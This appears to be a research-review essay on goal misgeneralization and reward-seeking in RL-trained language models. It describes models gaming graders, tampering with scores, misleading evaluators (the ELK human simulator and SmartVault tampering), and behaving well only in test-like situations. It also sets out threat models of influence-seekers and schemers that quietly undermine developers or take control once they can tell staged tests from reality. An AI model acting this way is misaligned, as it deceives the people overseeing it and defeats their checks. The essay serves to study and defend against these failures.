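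*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) used only four environments and found narrower effects. Each environment was a small "vulnerability game" with a different flaw. A model could score well by behaving safely only in test-like situations, overstating its confidence, exploiting a crude measure of quality, or interfering with its recorded score. Models often discovered these shortcuts without being told to look for them, and their ordinary performance sometimes stayed the same or improved.

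The shortcuts carried over to other tasks in what the paper calls "structured but limited ways". They also passed from one model to another when the second trained on examples written by the first. In several cases, a shortcut was harder to remove from a model that had learned it through reinforcement learning than from one that had copied it. This may be because the first kind of model had practised the shortcut in more situations it had created itself, though the study does not establish this.

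### How a habit becomes tied to its context

Dubiński and colleagues show most clearly how a mixture of training data can hide a bad tendency. They started from the finding that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code without telling the user also gives harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. One proposed remedy is to mix plenty of good examples into the training data.

In their simplest experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. The recipes for fish dishes, 20% of the total, contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but it sometimes did when the researchers changed the questions slightly to mention fishing or the sea. For example, a user who was bored on a road trip always got an acceptable answer, but a user who was bored on a fishing trip got a misaligned one 8.7% of the time.

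They then mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. This reduced GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers to standard questions to less than 0.4%, even when 90% of its training examples were insecure code. But when a system prompt told the model to format its answer as Python code, the rate was 25.0% for the 90% mixture and still 22.3% when only 20% of the examples were insecure code.

Giving the good examples afterwards worked better. After fine-tuning on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt and almost never without it. In the mixture, the insecure examples had kept reinforcing the habit throughout training. In the sequence, nothing renewed it once the second stage began. (All these experiments used fine-tuning on examples, so reinforcement learning might differ in degree.)

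Jan Betley (2026) offers an explanation in *RL creates split personas*. An environment that rewards cheating teaches a model that cheating is acceptable both in general and in situations like that one. Environments that reward honesty counteract the general lesson but do much less to counteract the specific one, because they involve other situations. Betley presents this as a way of thinking about the problem, without new experiments.

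A small calculation makes the argument more precise. Let the model's tendency to cheat in context $k$ be

$$v_k=g+c_k,$$

where $g$ is a general tendency that applies everywhere and $c_k$ applies only in that context. Suppose that training pushes $v_k$ towards a target $t_k$, which is $1$ where cheating pays and $-1$ where honesty pays. If both parts start at zero and each correction changes them equally, then training on $n$ contexts ends with

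$$g=\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=1}^{n}t_k.$$

A context that the model has never met has no specific tendency yet, so its behaviour there depends on $g$ alone.

| Training contexts | Tendency to cheat in coding | Tendency in a new context |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, where cheating pays | 1 | 0.5 |
| The same, plus three contexts where honesty pays | 1 | −0.4 |
| All four, after repairing the flaw in coding | −1 | −0.8 |
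| Health only, where honesty pays | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Twelve contexts without coding, where honesty pays | −0.92 | −0.92 |

The first row resembles emergent misalignment, since cheating in one context spreads to others. In the second row, the good contexts have reversed the general tendency, so a test in a new context would look fine. But the model still cheats in coding as much as before, because its coding-specific tendency has grown from 0.5 to 1.4 to make up for the change in $g$. The fourth row matches the transfer from health conversations in OpenAI's study, and the last row shows what wider coverage could add.

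The model is much too simple to predict actual figures. It treats all contexts as equally different, whereas a real network would carry more over from coding to engineering than to cooking. It also leaves out features that many contexts share, such as a visible grader, which seems to have mattered most for Hacker-Opus.

In the cheese maze, the reward was always for the cheese, so one policy was best in every maze, and moving the cheese taught the mouse to look for it. In the second row of the table, by contrast, training rewards honesty in some contexts and cheating in others. A model earns the highest score by behaving differently in each, and adding more contexts that reward honesty gives it no reason to stop cheating where cheating is rewarded.

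### One broad goal or a habit for each context

The results so far are mixed. Anthropic's persona selection model supports the view that training produces broad tendencies. It treats a language model as something like an author who can write many characters, one of which is the assistant. If training makes the assistant honest about medicine, the simplest change may be to make it an honest character in general, which would explain why training on health conversations reduced cheating in code. It would also explain why training on insecure code alone made models behave badly in unrelated conversations.

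The evidence for a single underlying trait is modest, though. Before their training experiments, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the scores of OpenAI models on many alignment evaluations. If all the evaluations measured the same thing, a model that did well on one would do well on the rest. The average rank correlation between them was 0.107, only a little more than chance would produce. The strongest common factor accounted for 28.2% of the variation, compared with about 15 to 21% expected by chance.

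Hacker-Opus is hard to describe as having one consistently bad character. Betley argues that reinforcement learning gives a model no reason to be consistent across contexts unless consistency earns reward. The model can then adopt whichever values and beliefs earn the most reward in each situation. If so, safety training might never make a model reliably safe as long as other environments reward misbehaviour, although Betley concedes that more safety training probably makes misbehaviour harder to learn. One commenter on the post reports, from informal experience, that models often answer honestly when asked in the middle of cheating whether they are doing what they should. That question is very different from the tasks in which cheating earned reward.

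In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist draws a different distinction, between reflex-like habits and the pursuit of goals. A model that has picked up an irritating writing style in training uses it everywhere, even when the user has asked it to stop. But models seem to pursue high scores in elaborate, adaptive ways mainly in situations that look graded. On this view, a model can pursue a goal very skilfully in only a narrow range of contexts, and a widespread habit need not be a goal. A critic replied that models cheat fairly often in everyday programming, outside any test. Nostalgebraist accepted that this may be true for some uses, since the argument was that behaviour depends on context.

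Cheating on everyday programming tasks is hard to interpret because these tasks resemble many training tasks. The model might be pursuing reward wherever it can, or it might just have a habit tied to programming. Telling these apart requires tests that change one thing at a time, such as keeping the programming task but removing every sign of a grader. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* found in seven experimental set-ups that models tie new traits to patterns in their training prompts, so test results can depend on whether those patterns are present. A remedy can therefore look effective only because the test left out the pattern that would have brought the trait back.

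Dubiński and colleagues found this with inoculation prompting, a method in which the training prompt openly asks for the bad behaviour or excuses it. This is meant to make the model less likely to treat the behaviour as part of its own character. The method greatly reduced misalignment under ordinary prompts in their tests. But in one experiment, when they repeated the training prompt to GPT-4.1, it gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written its training examples, and 11.6% if it had written them itself. In other experiments, harmless prompts had a similar effect, including some that told the model to do the opposite.

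For the designer, what the contexts have in common therefore matters more than how many there are. Adding tools to safety training helped because the unsafe situations involved tools and the original safety training did not. Adding another hundred chat topics would probably have helped less. The grader is harder to vary, since reinforcement learning always needs one. A reply to Nostalgebraist's essay suggests that more complex graders and realistic prompts at least make it harder for a model to guess what the grader rewards, and that the easiest way to score well may then be to do what the user would reasonably want. Every environment would still have a grader, but it would be less useful to the model as a guide.

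## Which wrong goals survive every variation of the environment?

A designer can easily move the coin, because the level generator already decides where it goes. Other features are harder to separate from the reward, and doing so may be expensive or dangerous. The reward itself accompanies success in every situation that training can include.

### When no level separates the goals

A designer can usually break a tie between two goals by building a level in which pursuing them earns different rewards. But if every level the designer can build is non-distinguishing, no reweighting, reordering or enlargement of the training set penalizes the spurious goal, and an adversary that searches for regret finds none. Theorem 2 doesn't help either, because it covers deployment only in levels that the adversary could have chosen. Which goal the agent learns then depends on inductive bias, and perhaps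 on which goal is stronger early in training.

Agents will not necessarily pursue the spurious goal, but it may be hard to predict which goals they will pursue. Dorn et al. (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, studied agents in a simple environment where the designer could specify some goals explicitly but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and often their choices were inexplicable. The researchers suggest that subtle features of the environment determined these choices.

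### What the defence takes for granted

Both assumptions behind varied training, that it can include distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct in them, may fail. Abdel Sadek and colleagues support the first by pointing to simulators and to models that generate environments, which let designers train agents in a very wide range of situations. If every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, they say, a designer may need a different approach. (An editor that creates distinguishing levels helps only if the environment can represent them.)

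A failure of the second assumption is worse than a failure of the first. If distinguishing levels reward the spurious goal, training favours that goal, and adding more of these levels makes the problem worse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain in rare levels and look for behaviour that is safe despite that uncertainty.

### Seeking the reward itself

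A reward-seeking agent acts on its beliefs about what the grader will reward, regardless of what the task or the user calls for. In CoinRun, such an agent would go for the coin wherever it was placed, because collecting it is rewarded. It would behave like an agent that wants coins unless collecting them stopped being rewarded, or it could give itself a high score without collecting a coin.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives two reasons why a goal such as reward-seeking might develop. First, a goal that applies in every context gets more reinforcement than a habit that applies in only a few, so varied training may even favour it. Second, a reward-seeker needs no further reason to want reward, whereas a schemer, an AI that seeks reward only as a means to a long-term end, has to keep checking that reward still serves that end. Training might erode this extra reasoning because it isn't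 needed to earn reward. Redwood Research adds that reward-seeking and similar goals are far from certain to arise.

An agent that wants reward will do well in almost every training environment, because training penalizes it only through the reward, which it can lose only by making a mistake. A designer could exploit such mistakes. Suppose a model believes that its grader runs only the visible tests, while a hidden check rewards only real solutions. If the model cheats, it loses reward, but training can correct the mistake by changing the model's belief about the grader instead of its goal. The model would then behave well wherever it suspected a hidden check.

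Breaking the correlation in a test is easier, because a test doesn't have to reward anything. For example, researchers revealed Hacker-Opus's tendencies by comparing situations with and without a clear grader. Redwood Research proposes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer an AI full control of its own weights and training process inside an isolated container. An AI that cares only about its current reward should set that reward to the maximum, even if it knows the developers may then decide not to deploy it.

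The AI may not believe the offer, however, since the developers could interrupt it and train against whatever it did. They could try to build a reputation for honesty, or train the AI to trust them, but neither is certain to work. Training on the tests is riskier still, because the AI might learn to distrust them, or training might select for what Redwood Research calls an influence-seeker, an AI that wants to keep its influence over how the deployed system behaves. Such an AI would turn down the reward to avoid discovery.

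Redwood Research also distinguishes an AI that wants a high reward for the whole episode from one that wants a high return for each separate action. The return following an action at time $t$ is

$$G_t=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2r_{t+2}+\cdots.$$

If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, $G_t$ equals that final reward for every action, so the two goals lead to the same behaviour. Redwood Research still considers the action-level goal less likely to lead to a takeover, because a single action is not enough to take over with and the AI might not cooperate with itself across actions. These two goals are easier to tell apart in training, since a designer can give different actions different rewards.

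### Telling evaluators what they will believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. Its predictor takes a plan of action and forecasts what the vault's camera will show. People judge the forecast video, and the system carries out plans whose videos look good. A complicated plan might look good because it replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera. The predictor must in some sense represent the tampering, or it could not forecast the misleading video.

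The researchers therefore consider adding a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They would train it on cases simple enough for people to answer confidently. Two reporters would do equally well on these cases:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and works out whether it is inside the vault.
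- The human simulator looks at the forecast video and the plan, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

The direct translator, which reports honestly, and the human simulator give different answers only when the evidence fools people. If the evaluators make no mistakes in training, both reporters match every label, and Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which one training would find. If the evaluators do make mistakes, the simulator fits the labels better. For example, if they get 10 of 1,000 questions wrong, the simulator can match all 1,000 labels, but the direct translator matches only 990. Training that required a score within 0.5% of perfect would then rule out the direct translator and keep the simulator, and collecting 100,000 labels of the same quality would not change this.

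For any fixed group of evaluators, this correlation holds in every environment because the labels are whatever those evaluators believe. A designer can break it by using better-informed evaluators. For example, the trainers could swap the diamond for a fake themselves and label the video as showing a fake. This would penalize a reporter that predicts what an uninformed viewer would believe, but not one that predicts what the trainers believe. Better evidence therefore leaves fewer situations in which the simulator misleads anyone, but providing it takes more effort as the deceptions become harder to stage.

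Christiano and colleagues make a similar point about extra cameras and sensors, which they consider sensible but at best "an empirical contingency". They want a method that works even in the worst case and argue that none of the richer datasets they examine meets this standard, though a designer might reasonably accept a weaker standard.

An alternative is to change the inductive bias. The human simulator's answers depend only on the plan and what the video shows, so they should vary less than honest answers would. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters for answers that are more variable or more sensitive to the predictor's internal state. It also gives a counterexample, in which a reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the possible worlds that a person would consider consistent with the video. Its answers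 would vary as required without being honest. When simulating a person is much simpler than translating, this trick is also simpler than translating.

Some researchers doubt that imperfect labels matter so much. A commenter on the forum post *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge* argues that reward reinforces particular computations inside a network rather than selecting policies directly, so an honest reporter might develop even if the reward can't judge honesty in every situation. This is a fair objection to treating dishonesty as inevitable, but it leaves open which computations training will reinforce when the honest and simulated answers agree.

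Researchers can study part of the problem now. *Benchmarks for Measurement Tampering Detection* covers cases in which an AI makes several measurements look good without achieving the outcome they should measure. In one method, researchers train a simple classifier on a model's internal activity, using trusted examples without tampering and examples in which the measurements disagree, which indicates tampering. The paper reports that the classifier sometimes detects tampering that fooled every sensor. Extra sensors can therefore help even if an AI can fool them all, because attempts that fool only some of them provide training examples.

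### Situations that nobody can stage

Some goals lead to different behaviour only when an agent has a real chance to do something drastic. Redwood Research expects an influence-seeking agent to behave well while developers can still replace it, and to become dangerous once it can confidently take control. Developers cannot give it a real chance to take control in training.

Developers can simulate the opportunity, but whether this helps depends on what the agent can detect. If a simulated crisis looks exactly like a real one, the agent has to respond to both in the same way, so penalizing bad behaviour in the simulation also discourages it in reality. If the agent can tell the two apart, the goal "behave well in simulations" earns full reward in every staged crisis. Designers can remove the clues they know about, but they can't confirm that none remain. Here the correlation is hard to break,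 and it gets harder as the agent becomes better at recognizing tests.

A different obstacle is that some goals concern periods much longer than a training episode. Longer episodes were enough in the monster game of Shah and colleagues, but nobody can extend an episode to several decades. Redwood Research describes influence-seekers as wanting influence over roughly the period in which developers select among models, and schemers as caring about the much longer term. Within a short training task, both have reason to do whatever will get them selected.

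A mixed goal would be even harder to find. According to Redwood Research, an AI that mainly wants reward but also cares a little about long-term power would probably still take the reward in an honest test. The same AI might undermine its developers in small ways that sacrifice little reward and are unlikely to be discovered. Developers who saw it take the reward would learn that it wants reward but miss its interest in long-term power, which matters most over decades.

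### Asking an expert

An agent could stop and ask for help when, in deployment, it first meets a situation where the intended goal and a wrong goal call for different actions. The designer doesn't need to have anticipated the situation, but someone must know what to do when it arises. In their CoinRun experiment, Trinh and colleagues provided an expert for this purpose, a second agent that they had trained on levels with randomly placed coins.

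Five rules used the agent's uncertainty about its next action to determine when to call the expert. Each rule took its threshold from the agent's behaviour in training, for example by calling the expert when the agent was less confident than in 80% of training steps. Another method used an anomaly detector, which looked for unfamiliar patterns either in the raw image or in the agent's internal features. Across 1,000 test levels, every method got the coin more often than the agent alone.

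At the same rate of calls, calling the expert at random times clearly beat all five uncertainty rules and roughly matched the anomaly detector. Much of the benefit therefore came from having a better player take some of the turns. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random calls tend to come earlier in a level, when the expert can still guide the agent to the coin, whereas the agent that called when uncertain mostly called too late.

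*Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) shows why uncertainty is a poor guide here. When a classifier relies on a spurious feature, its confidence depends on that feature too. In a simple two-feature example, the classifier was highly confident across a large region where it was wrong. Labelling only the points where it was uncertain improved it little, because it already classified those points correctly. Similarly, an agent that runs to the right has no reason to be uncertain when it passes a coin.

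In a much larger test, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when an agent should hand over control to an expert, evaluating more than 2,600 policies in 19 environments. The researchers penalised the agent for each step the expert took and measured performance at several penalty sizes. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of near-optimal policies trained on the test tasks with the expert present.

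Danesh and colleagues simulated the test to choose among policies without seeing the test tasks. The original agent acted as the expert, and a weaker agent, trained on fewer tasks, acted as the one needing help. This worked well in their experiments. But the weaker agent fails because it lacks skill, so the procedure may favour policies that detect incompetence over ones that detect a skilled agent pursuing the wrong goal.

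Asking for help also does little about the human simulator, because the expert may be the very person whom the evidence fools.

### Putting the goal into words

A designer can also tell the agent the goal. The policy is then $\pi(a\mid s,z)$, where $z$ is an instruction such as "get the coin". Starace (2023) investigated this approach, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe as an attempt to shift the agent's inductive bias towards the intended goal.

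An instruction adds nothing if it never changes. An agent that sees "get the coin" in every CoinRun level can ignore the sentence and run to the right. The instruction becomes informative if the agent also trains on others, such as "get the gem" or "go to the wall", and is rewarded for following each one. It may then learn what "get" and "coin" mean from those tasks and apply the meanings in CoinRun, even though the words made no difference there during training. A network that has already learned from a large body of text has an even better start, because the text describes coins in many places other than the right-hand end of a level.

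A clear instruction doesn't guarantee that a model will pursue the goal it describes. Shah and colleagues told the language model Gopher its task in words, and it still asked the user redundant questions. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) instead uses a language model to give feedback on the agent. This could supply judgements where the original reward is uninformative, but the language model would be another grader that a reward-seeking agent could try to please.

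What a model learned from text can also help identify a spurious trait. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) considers training examples that teach a task together with an unrelated trait, such as a harmful persona. The method assumes that the task and the trait were independent in the text the model first learned from. The trait is then more surprising to the model than the task is, so it produces a larger change in the network, which the method can detect. This assumption seems less safe for the human simulator, because what is true and what people believe usually coincide in ordinary text. A reporter that merely repeats what people believe might therefore not be surprising.

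### Keeping more than one hypothesis

Ordinary training produces one policy or classifier, even if several fit the data. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, propose learning several and choosing between them afterwards. Their method, DivDis, needs labelled training data and a set of unlabelled examples from the new situation. It gives one network two or more outputs, called heads, and works in two stages:

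1. Diversify: train every head to fit the labelled data, while making the heads' predictions on the unlabelled examples as independent of each other as possible.
2. Disambiguate: find the unlabelled examples on which the heads disagree most, ask a person to label a few of them, and keep the head that gets the most right.

The first stage measures dependence by mutual information. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of unlabelled examples for which one head predicts $a$ and the other predicts $b$. Then

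$$I=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

With two equally common labels, $I$ is about 0.69 if the heads always agree. It is the same if they always disagree, because a head that always gives the opposite answer still relies on the same feature. It is zero if all four combinations of answers are equally common, as they would be if one head relied on the bird and the other on an unrelated background.

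Lee and colleagues tested this on bird pictures in which every labelled waterbird appeared over water and every labelled landbird over land. On the hardest of the four combinations of bird and background, DivDis was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary pair of networks. With four labels from the new situation, it outperformed two other methods that used 128.

The retrained agent in *CoinRun* also depended on a person's choice between hypotheses. The agent first explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins and recorded the first 50 steps of each. An algorithm called ACE compared these images with the training data and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. The person could choose between them by looking at just two pictures, one typical of each. A "prudent" agent, which maximized the average of the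 two candidates without any human choice, got the coin in 65.4% of levels, about halfway between the standard agent and the agent trained with the human choice. Averaging is reasonable in CoinRun because the agent can often fetch the coin and then run to the end, but where two goals conflict, the agent would have to sacrifice one.

These methods relax the assumption that the reward is correct throughout the distinguishing situations, because a few labels or one human choice can be enough. But the unlabelled examples must still include such situations. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) varied how strongly the two features were correlated in the unlabelled pictures. As the correlation approached 100%, DivDis could do no better than chance, and neither could D-BAT, a parallel method from *Agree to Disagree* (2022) that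 makes its hypotheses disagree as much as possible.

DivDis worked best when the features agreed in half the unlabelled pictures, and D-BAT when they never agreed. At other rates of agreement, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. Using the second-best network and pretraining method instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and learning more hypotheses didn't recover the loss. With one such network, D-BAT scored 57.1% on the bird pictures whether it learned two hypotheses or five.

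Benoit and colleagues prove that diversity alone isn't enough. For $n$ unlabelled examples with two possible labels, there is a set of $2n-1$ hypotheses that all fit the training data, but any two agree on at most half of the examples and none is right more than half the time. With 1,000 examples, a designer could have 1,999 very different hypotheses, none of them useful. The method finds sensible candidates only because the network's inductive bias favours them.

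Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, made the approach less sensitive to the mix of unlabelled examples. Their version of ACE assumes only a minimum share of examples on which the hypotheses should differ. It trains the hypotheses to differ more confidently only on the examples where they already differ most. Averaged over six datasets, a version with a minimum of 10% did best when the true share was 10%, and a version with a minimum of 50% did best when the true share was 50% or more. The second version did poorly when the true share was below 50%, so the designer still needs a rough idea of how often the goals diverge.

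Daniels and colleagues also report competitive results on the measurement tampering benchmark, without using the measurements that an AI might have tampered with. This is the closest that any of these methods has come to the SmartVault. In a real vault, though, a person might be unable to label the examples on which two reporters disagreed, because the evidence could fool the person too. Lee and colleagues also suggest choosing between heads by looking at what each one relies on. In one of their tests, each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle, and a visualization showed that one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. The same approach might reveal whether a reporter uses the predictor's information about the diamond or only the forecast video, but it would require a much better understanding of the predictor than a map of image regions provides.

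## Can more varied training make a wrong goal more likely?

Varied training weakens goals that lead to high reward in only some situations, but reward-seeking can lead to high reward in every situation that is graded. A designer who removes every shortcut that works in only one environment might therefore leave reward-seeking as the strategy that training reinforces most.

Suppose there are ten training environments, each with a different shortcut that adds 0.1 to the reward there and nothing elsewhere. Reward-seeking adds only 0.02, but it does so in every environment, and reinforcing it in one strengthens it equally in the others. If a model trains in only one environment, the shortcut there gets five times as much reinforcement as reward-seeking. If it divides the same amount of training among all ten, each shortcut gets a tenth as much reinforcement (0.01), while reward-seeking still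 gets 0.02.

The same reasoning applies to the intended goal, which also earns reward in every environment if the grader is accurate. That is why moving the cheese helps in a maze, and it may be why OpenAI's training on health conversations improved behaviour in other domains. Variety alone gives reward-seeking no advantage over the intended goal. An advantage has to come from something else, such as a few flawed graders that reward cheating, or a model's existing tendency to think about its grader.

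### A race between two ways of solving a task

*Physics of RL* (2026) presents a toy model of this worry. It first observes that reward-seeking need not develop, even in an endless training run, because a model could in principle memorize a good action for every training situation without representing the idea of reward.

In the toy model, every attempt at a task is either reward-seeking, meaning that the model reasons about getting reward and acts on that reasoning, or it is not. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that are reward-seeking. Let $s$ be the average reward of those attempts, and $\ell$ the average reward of the others. The post calls $\ell$ the local skill, because it comes from habits that work in one environment and may not carry over to the next. The model's average reward is

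$$\bar r=p\,s+(1-p)\,\ell .$$

Training changes all three quantities. To keep them between 0 and 1, the toy model makes each one an S-shaped function of an underlying number that can take any value: $p=\sigma(z)$, $s=\sigma(x)$ and $\ell=\sigma(y)$, with $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. A simple set of equations that fits the post's description comes from pushing each underlying number in the direction that raises $\bar r$:

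$$\dot z=k_z\,p(1-p)(s-\ell),\qquad \dot x=k_x\,p\,s(1-s),\qquad \dot y=k_y\,(1-p)\,\ell(1-\ell).$$

The dots mean rates of change. In the first equation, reward-seeking becomes more common as long as it earns more than the local approach. In the other two, each skill improves with practice, in proportion to how often the model uses it, and improves more slowly as it nears its maximum. The constants $k$ set how easily each quantity changes.

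Reward-seeking usually starts out rare, so the local skill gets nearly all the practice. According to the post, reward-seeking can still win in a single environment in two ways. It can start out more effective, as long as the local skill doesn't catch up too quickly, or it can start with no advantage but improve fast enough to overtake the local skill.

A simple case shows how close the race can be. (The numbers are illustrative and not the post's.) Suppose reward-seeking already succeeds every time, so $s=1$ and only $p$ and $\ell$ can change. Dividing the first equation by the third and integrating gives

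$$F(p_{\text{end}})-F(p_{\text{start}})=\frac{k_z}{k_y}\,\bigl[F(\ell_{\text{end}})-F(\ell_{\text{start}})\bigr],\qquad F(u)=\ln\frac{u}{1-u}-\frac1u .$$

If the local approach starts with a 20% success rate, $k_z=k_y$, and training stops when that rate reaches 99%, the right-hand side is almost exactly 10. A model that starts with 5% reward-seeking attempts ends with only about 9%, because by then the local approach works so well that switching gains almost nothing. Reward-seeking has to start at about 10% of attempts to make up half of them by the end.

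### What more environments change

Now suppose there are $N$ identical environments, and a fraction $c$ of any change in $p$ carries over from each environment to every other. The propensity for reward-seeking then changes as if $k_z$ were $1+(N-1)c$ times as large. If local skills don't carry over at all, $k_y$ stays the same. With $c=0.1$, the starting share that reward-seeking needs falls as follows:

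| Environments | Starting share of reward-seeking needed to win |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 5.5% |
| 100 | 0.94% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% |

With 100 environments, the model that started at 5% reaches 50% reward-seeking when the local approach still succeeds only 28% of the time. Beyond 100 environments, each tenfold increase in environments lowers this threshold about tenfold. This is close to a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales, the pattern that *Physics of RL* reports and calls a scaling law.

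But the threshold falls only because reward-seeking carries over to other environments and local skills don't. If both carried over equally well, both constants would grow by the same factor, and the threshold in this example would stay at 10% however many environments were added. If local skills carried over better, adding environments would make reward-seeking less likely. Much ordinary competence does carry over; for example, a model that learns to debug one program gets better at debugging others.

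The post also simulates varied environments by placing each one at a random point in an abstract space, making transfer decrease with distance, and drawing the starting skills at random. The same trend appeared with anywhere from 1 to 10,000 environments, provided that reward-seeking was more effective on average than direct skills and transferred at least as well. The simulations rescaled distances to make results from different spaces comparable, so the absolute numbers of environments mean little, although the slopes of the lines are still meaningful.

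These results are also harder to apply to real training because the toy model trains on all environments in parallel until performance levels off, so adding environments adds training. A developer with a fixed budget would have to train less on each environment, which would limit the local skills but also leave less time for reward-seeking to spread.

### What the toy model leaves out

*Physics of RL* calls several of its own assumptions strong and unrealistic. It treats every attempt as either reward-seeking or not, describes the tendency to seek reward with a single number per environment, and simply adds up transfer from different environments. It also assumes that getting better at a task the ordinary way doesn't improve the reward-seeking approach. This probably understates the strength of reward-seeking, since a reward-seeking model can still use all its programming knowledge. The post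 also considers a version in which ordinary learning helps reward-seeking but not the reverse, and predicts that reward-seeking would win more easily. Training on increasingly difficult environments in sequence, instead of all at once, didn't seem to change the qualitative conclusions.

One commenter wanted the model to account for how hard a skill is to learn, which could make reward-seeking either more or less likely. If one general habit of reward-seeking can replace hundreds of separate skills, it is easier to learn than they are, and training might converge on it from almost any starting point. But if reward-seeking works only on top of the skills for each task, training has to teach those skills anyway, and thinking about the grader takes extra effort that may not increase reward.

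The same commenter pointed out that a skill can carry over well without being reward-seeking, as arithmetic does. This seems to me the stronger objection to reading the toy model as a prediction about wrong goals.

In the toy model, training favours strategies that are effective and general, and doing what the user wants could be both. The model doesn't represent that strategy separately, so it can't show whether training would favour it over pursuing a wrong goal.

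Other comments were about what the post means by reward-seeking. One commenter asked whether the post was trying to separate good outcomes from bad. The post's author said it was not, since a reward-seeker might behave terribly in new situations, or perfectly well if it asked itself what a good grader would reward there. The commenter then objected that the definition seemed to merge the question of whether an AI plans ahead with the question of whether it treats the grading process as something it could change.

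The amount of transfer is also an empirical matter and depends on which situations a model treats as alike. Hacker-Opus carried its cheating over to other graded tasks but mostly not to ungraded ones. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, warns in the toy model's terms that blurring the boundary between graded and ungraded tasks could backfire. If developers removed general knowledge about automated graders from a model, it might go on following graders to the letter but stop connecting the habit with graders. The habit could then spread to work that people judge. Puria doesn't consider this the most likely outcome, and offers it to show how hard it is to predict the effects of such changes.

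### Traits that rise along with the reward

A tendency can also spread without being useful. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, study this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. Let $h$ be the amount of the trait in an answer, $T$ its average over all the model's answers, and $\omega$ the factor by which one training update multiplies an answer's probability. Then

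$$\Delta T=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,h)+\mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta h].$$

The second term is zero if the trait is visible in the answer itself, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. The covariance then equals the whole change. Suppose 40% of answers are flattering, and an update multiplies the probability of flattering answers by 1.06 on average and the probability of other answers by 0.96. The share of flattering answers rises to 42.4%, regardless of why the two multipliers differ.

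In a small simulation, Soubki and colleagues gave each possible answer a hidden quality that determined its reward. They also included a trait that had no effect on reward but tended to occur in higher-quality answers. The trait became more common during training. When it tended to occur in lower-quality answers instead, it became rarer.

They then trained a language model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a user's suggested answer, and only correct answers earned reward. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the test. When they were right 25% of the time or less, it ended up ignoring them. The sum of the estimated covariances was within 0.033 of the measured change.

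A question with a wrong suggestion is a distinguishing level, so about half the levels in one of these runs were distinguishing, yet the model still learned the spurious goal. In CoinRun, making 2% of levels distinguishing was enough to prevent most of the failure. A likely reason is that such a small model was bad at arithmetic, so following a suggestion that was right half the time earned more reward than working out the answer. With four options, suggestions that are right 25% of the time are no better than guessing, which fits the point at which the habit of following them disappeared. Each run lasted only 100 updates, and a longer one might have taught the model enough arithmetic to stop relying on suggestions.

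The team also tracked 15 internal features of a larger model as it trained on word problems. Features that were associated with correct answers at the start generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active, mostly within the first five updates. The equation also explained these changes well. But Soubki and colleagues stress that the equation accounts for changes between two versions of a model and can't forecast a whole training run.

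None of their experiments varied the number of environments, but the equation implies that variety can cancel accidental links between a trait and success, though not a link that holds in every environment. An update changes the model's answers but not how often each environment comes up, so the overall covariance is the average of the covariances within the environments. A trait with a covariance of +0.03 in half of the environments and −0.03 in the other half therefore stays where it is on average, while a trait with only +0.01 in every environment rises.

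Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper tests the framework on several models and training pipelines. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

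That prediction tests more than whether the framework correctly describes changes in a trait, because it also depends on how far reward-seeking carries over between environments and which other general strategies the model could learn instead. It is more useful than the toy model's prediction in one respect, because holding compute fixed separates the effect of variety from the effect of more training.

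### Siding with the grader

To find out whether reward-seeking grows during real training, researchers need to measure it in models that mostly behave well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) does this by changing what a model believes about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changes to match.

Researchers fine-tune two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one style of Python code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the two styles are swapped. Both copies then write code. If each copy uses the style that the grader rewards in its documents, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'.

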